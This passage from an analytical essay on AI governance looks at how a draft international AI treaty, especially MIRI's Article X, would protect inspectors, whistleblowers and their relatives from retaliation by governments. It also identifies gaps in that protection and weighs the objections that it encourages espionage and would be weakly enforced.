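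The 2023 decision may be the most useful warning for AI, because the rules formally allow it. A state must consent to each IAEA inspector and can withdraw that consent later, so it can remove an inspector whose findings it dislikes without arresting them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, giving a state 30 days to reject a name on the list of inspectors and barring it from removing anyone from an inspection team once it has notice of the inspection.

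### Article X of a draft AI treaty

The most detailed proposal to protect AI reporters from governments is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause a catastrophe. Under the treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would ban large AI training runs, track AI chips and restrict some research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls it one example of such an agreement.

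Article X protects "Covered Whistleblowers", people who in good faith give the coalition or one of its member governments credible information about a past, attempted or planned violation, or about another activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction. They can be employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers or anyone else with important information. The article covers more kinds of people than the American and European whistleblower laws do, but fewer kinds of danger. An engineer who reported that a model could help someone kill ten thousand people would be protected only if the model also violated the treaty. An outside auditor would be protected if she took her finding to the coalition, but apparently not if she only published it.

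The article also covers "Associated Persons", meaning family members and close associates who help with a disclosure or are in danger because of it. Unlike Article 4(4) of the EU's Whistleblower Directive, it does not require a work-related connection, so a reporter's brother who teaches at a school would qualify.

Member governments would have to "prohibit and prevent" retaliation against both groups. This includes retaliation by employers, such as dismissal, demotion and blacklisting, and measures that mostly only states can take, such as criminal prosecution, imprisonment, visa cancellation and restrictions on movement. The list ends with "other adverse measures", so a government couldn't avoid the prohibition by inventing a new penalty. An exit ban imposed because of a disclosure would clearly violate the prohibition.

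Contract terms would be void wherever they limited a protected disclosure. A nondisclosure agreement could still stop an engineer from selling a training method, but not from reporting a hidden data center to the coalition. The coalition and its members would have to run confidential channels that accept anonymous reports, and could reveal a reporter's identity only when strictly necessary.

Member governments would also offer asylum or humanitarian protection to reporters and their families, issue safe-conduct travel documents, and arrange secure transit. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution on certain grounds, and Scher and colleagues think it may need an amendment to cover AI whistleblowing. As precedents, they cite a 1949 US law that let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 US law that offered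 up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

Safe-conduct papers will not get a person past her own country's border guards. Someone with an exit ban would have to reach an embassy or leave secretly, and the draft doesn't explain how either would work. The offer of asylum most helps people who are already abroad, such as an engineer at a conference who realizes she can't safely go home.

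### What the draft leaves out

The draft would send many people to work in places where a government could coerce them. Under Article IV, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be physically present to approve larger training runs. Article IX would place auditors from both countries inside high-risk organizations. These articles don't give inspectors immunity from arrest or lawsuits, and neither do the articles on the coalition's staff, chip monitoring and inspections. An inspector could perhaps claim protection as a Covered Whistleblower, but she would have to show that the state arrested her because of her report, while immunity would rule out the arrest whatever the motive. The drafters could fill this gap by copying the chemical weapons rules almost word for word.

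The inspected state also has too much control over who inspects it. Under Article X, both the state that requests a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) and the state that receives it must approve the inspectors. A government could reject anyone who had ever embarrassed it, or favor inspectors whose parents live within reach of its police. The coalition would keep lists of approved inspectors, which would solve much of the problem if states had to object to names in advance and then accept any team drawn from the list.

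Two other clauses undermine the promise of confidentiality. The coalition may interview researchers about forbidden work, but the researcher's home state may oversee the interview "to ensure no misconduct", and few people will accuse a government in front of its own official. Article X also requires the coalition's technical staff to pass everything they receive to the United States and China, unfiltered and in full. Read literally, this requirement would cover a Chinese engineer's report about a secret Chinese project. That conflicts with the confidentiality clause, so the final text would have to state explicitly that confidentiality prevails.

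Enforcement would depend on the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China and decide by consensus. Mistreating a reporter would violate the treaty, but the council would have to find that it happened, so either country could block a finding against itself. Either could also block an inspection of its own data centers.

A version of the treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's leaders, avoids this veto. Under its *Article III*, the council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and would decide most matters by majority vote. The council could then rule against a great power, though this might also make a great power less willing to join. Under *Article X*, the inspected state would still approve the inspectors. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the same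 website, acknowledges that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law", and a treaty lawyer would probably have caught some of these gaps.

### Can any treaty make it safe to speak?

Some researchers doubt that better drafting would be enough. Harack, Trager and colleagues considered a more ambitious scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford study of how states could check each other's compliance. Everyone in a designated group of staff would regularly travel, one at a time, to a secure building in a neutral place, where they could report a violation. Because everyone would have to go, making the trip would not identify anyone as a reporter. A reporter and her family might then get permanent sanctuary in a third country.

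To protect both state secrets and the people reporting, each visitor might answer only yes or no to whether there was a violation. If forty visiting engineers answered and the two governments saw only the number of yeses, they would learn from a total of one that somebody had reported a violation, but not who.

Harack and colleagues conclude that a determined state could still defeat the scheme. It could keep the forbidden project away from those forty people, or choose only loyal people. It could also privately threaten them or "their loved ones", and punish all forty if the total was not zero. No inspector can prove that nobody made a threat, so Harack and colleagues think whistleblower schemes can help in open settings such as academic research but not in militaries or secret government projects. They put more trust in monitoring the chips that AI runs on.

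Cameras and sensors would also protect people, because a state gains much less by silencing one inspector if the equipment can show that a data center is breaking the rules. Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University similarly put monitoring first. They propose continuously tracking things such as chip exports and power use, and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

One database covers 99 arrangements for checking compliance with arms control agreements signed between 1959 and 2015. In agreements between two states, the states inspected each other 95% of the time. In agreements among many states, an international body did the inspecting in 47% of cases. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) used the same data and found that international bodies handled 9 of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections. These inspections are the most likely to anger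 a government, so inspectors most need immunity when carrying them out. MIRI's draft relies heavily on two rival powers and their intelligence agencies, which fits the pattern for agreements between two states but gives inspectors a weaker claim to neutrality.

### The inspector's brother

In a hypothetical case, an inspector for the coalition reports an undeclared data center in the country where she grew up. Four days later, police there arrest her brother for tax fraud. He did hide some income, but so did several of his neighbors, and the police have left them alone.

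If the country has independent courts, a judge might release the brother on bail and ask why the police picked him, but he could still lose. In the United States, under *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), people who claim that the police arrested them for their speech usually lose if the police had good grounds for the arrest, unless they can show that the police ignored others who did the same thing. How the police treated his neighbors would therefore matter a great deal. But that rule concerns people punished for their own speech, and the brother has said nothing. An evaluator outside the executive branch could not get him out, but it could confirm his sister's finding and publish it, which would make holding him less useful.

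Immunity would protect the inspector but not her brother. A diplomat's family shares the diplomat's immunity only if they live in the same household and are not citizens of the host country. In the Mazilu case, Judge Jens Evensen wrote in a separate opinion that an expert's protection must extend to the family "to a reasonable extent", but the court as a whole did not adopt his view. Even if it had, no government would agree to exempt an inspector's relatives from tax law.

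MIRI's draft comes closest to helping him. Article X protects family members endangered by a disclosure, as he is, and forbids imprisoning them in retaliation. Another member government could raise the case, and his country would have to explain itself within five days, which it would do by sending the tax file. The council would then have to decide whether the arrest was retaliation, with no rule on who has to prove what. The listed remedies include extra monitoring, the surrender of AI hardware, sanctions and a recommendation that members take stronger protective action, but not the release of a prisoner.

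Asylum would not protect an auditor's or reporter's relatives who stayed behind. When the Chinese activist Chen Guangcheng escaped from house arrest in 2012, he took refuge in the American embassy and eventually left for the United States with his wife and children. His nephew stayed in China, where a court sentenced him to more than three years in prison for injuring officials who had broken into his home looking for Chen.

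The best remedy would combine Article X with the procedure from the Cumaraswamy case. The head of the inspectorate would certify that an arrest appeared to be connected to an inspection. The country's courts would have to consider that certificate first, and the state would have to show that it would have made the arrest anyway. The brother would still be subject to tax law, but the state would have to explain why it treated him differently from his neighbors. If it couldn't, the treaty should require his release. In a country without independent courts, an outside panel would have to decide, and the state might ignore its decision.

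An inspectorate could also avoid sending people to countries where they have relatives. That would protect some families, but it would exclude many of the inspectors who speak the language well enough to notice a forged document. Inspectors should at least be able to refuse such an assignment without explaining why.

### Espionage, false claims and weak enforcement

Governments will object, with some reason, that these protections encourage espionage. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. MIRI's draft covers informants and national intelligence agencies in the same article, and Scher and colleagues admit that rewarding whistleblowers might look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". The draft also protects people who report to any member government instead of the coalition,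 so a Chinese engineer who gave evidence to the CIA could claim protection, as could an American who gave it to the Chinese government.

Neither government is likely to sign that. Limiting protection to reports made through the coalition's own confidential channel would remove much of the objection, as long as the channel did not automatically pass on the reporter's name. Inspectors also pose less of a risk in AI than in some other fields. Harack and colleagues think that an inspector walking through a data center would see little beyond what she came to check, such as the layout, the chips and how they connect. They advise states to keep military secrets in separate buildings. Immunity also need not protect spies, because the 1946 convention requires the UN secretary-general to waive an expert's immunity where it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests.

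An AI engineer could also invent a violation, such as a secret data center, to get asylum. But this kind of claim is easier to check than most asylum claims, because a large data center uses a lot of power and shows up on satellite images. The host country could give the engineer temporary protection while the coalition investigated, and could cap the number of places, as the American laws of 1949 and 1992 did.

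People whose reports turn out to be wrong are a harder case. An engineer might honestly mistake a permitted project for a banned one, and her government might be just as angry as if she had been right. Sending her home because her evidence was weak could put her in prison. Whether she can stay should therefore depend on the danger she faces, and the accuracy of her report should matter only in deciding whether she lied.

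The most serious objection is weak enforcement. Romania cut Mazilu off from the UN for about two years, and Iran kept its seat at the IAEA after detaining an inspector. Powerful countries can expect even weaker enforcement. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states have historically not requested challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

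The same idea could protect people. A treaty could provide that when a member state detains an inspector, a reporter or one of their relatives, a neutral visitor must see the prisoner within a few days and all members must receive a report. If the state refused, the coalition would stop approving its larger training runs until it complied. Neither step would need a vote, so the detaining state could not veto them. A government that cared enough about its secret could still accept the penalty and keep a reporter's brother in jail, but this would draw attention to the site she had reported.
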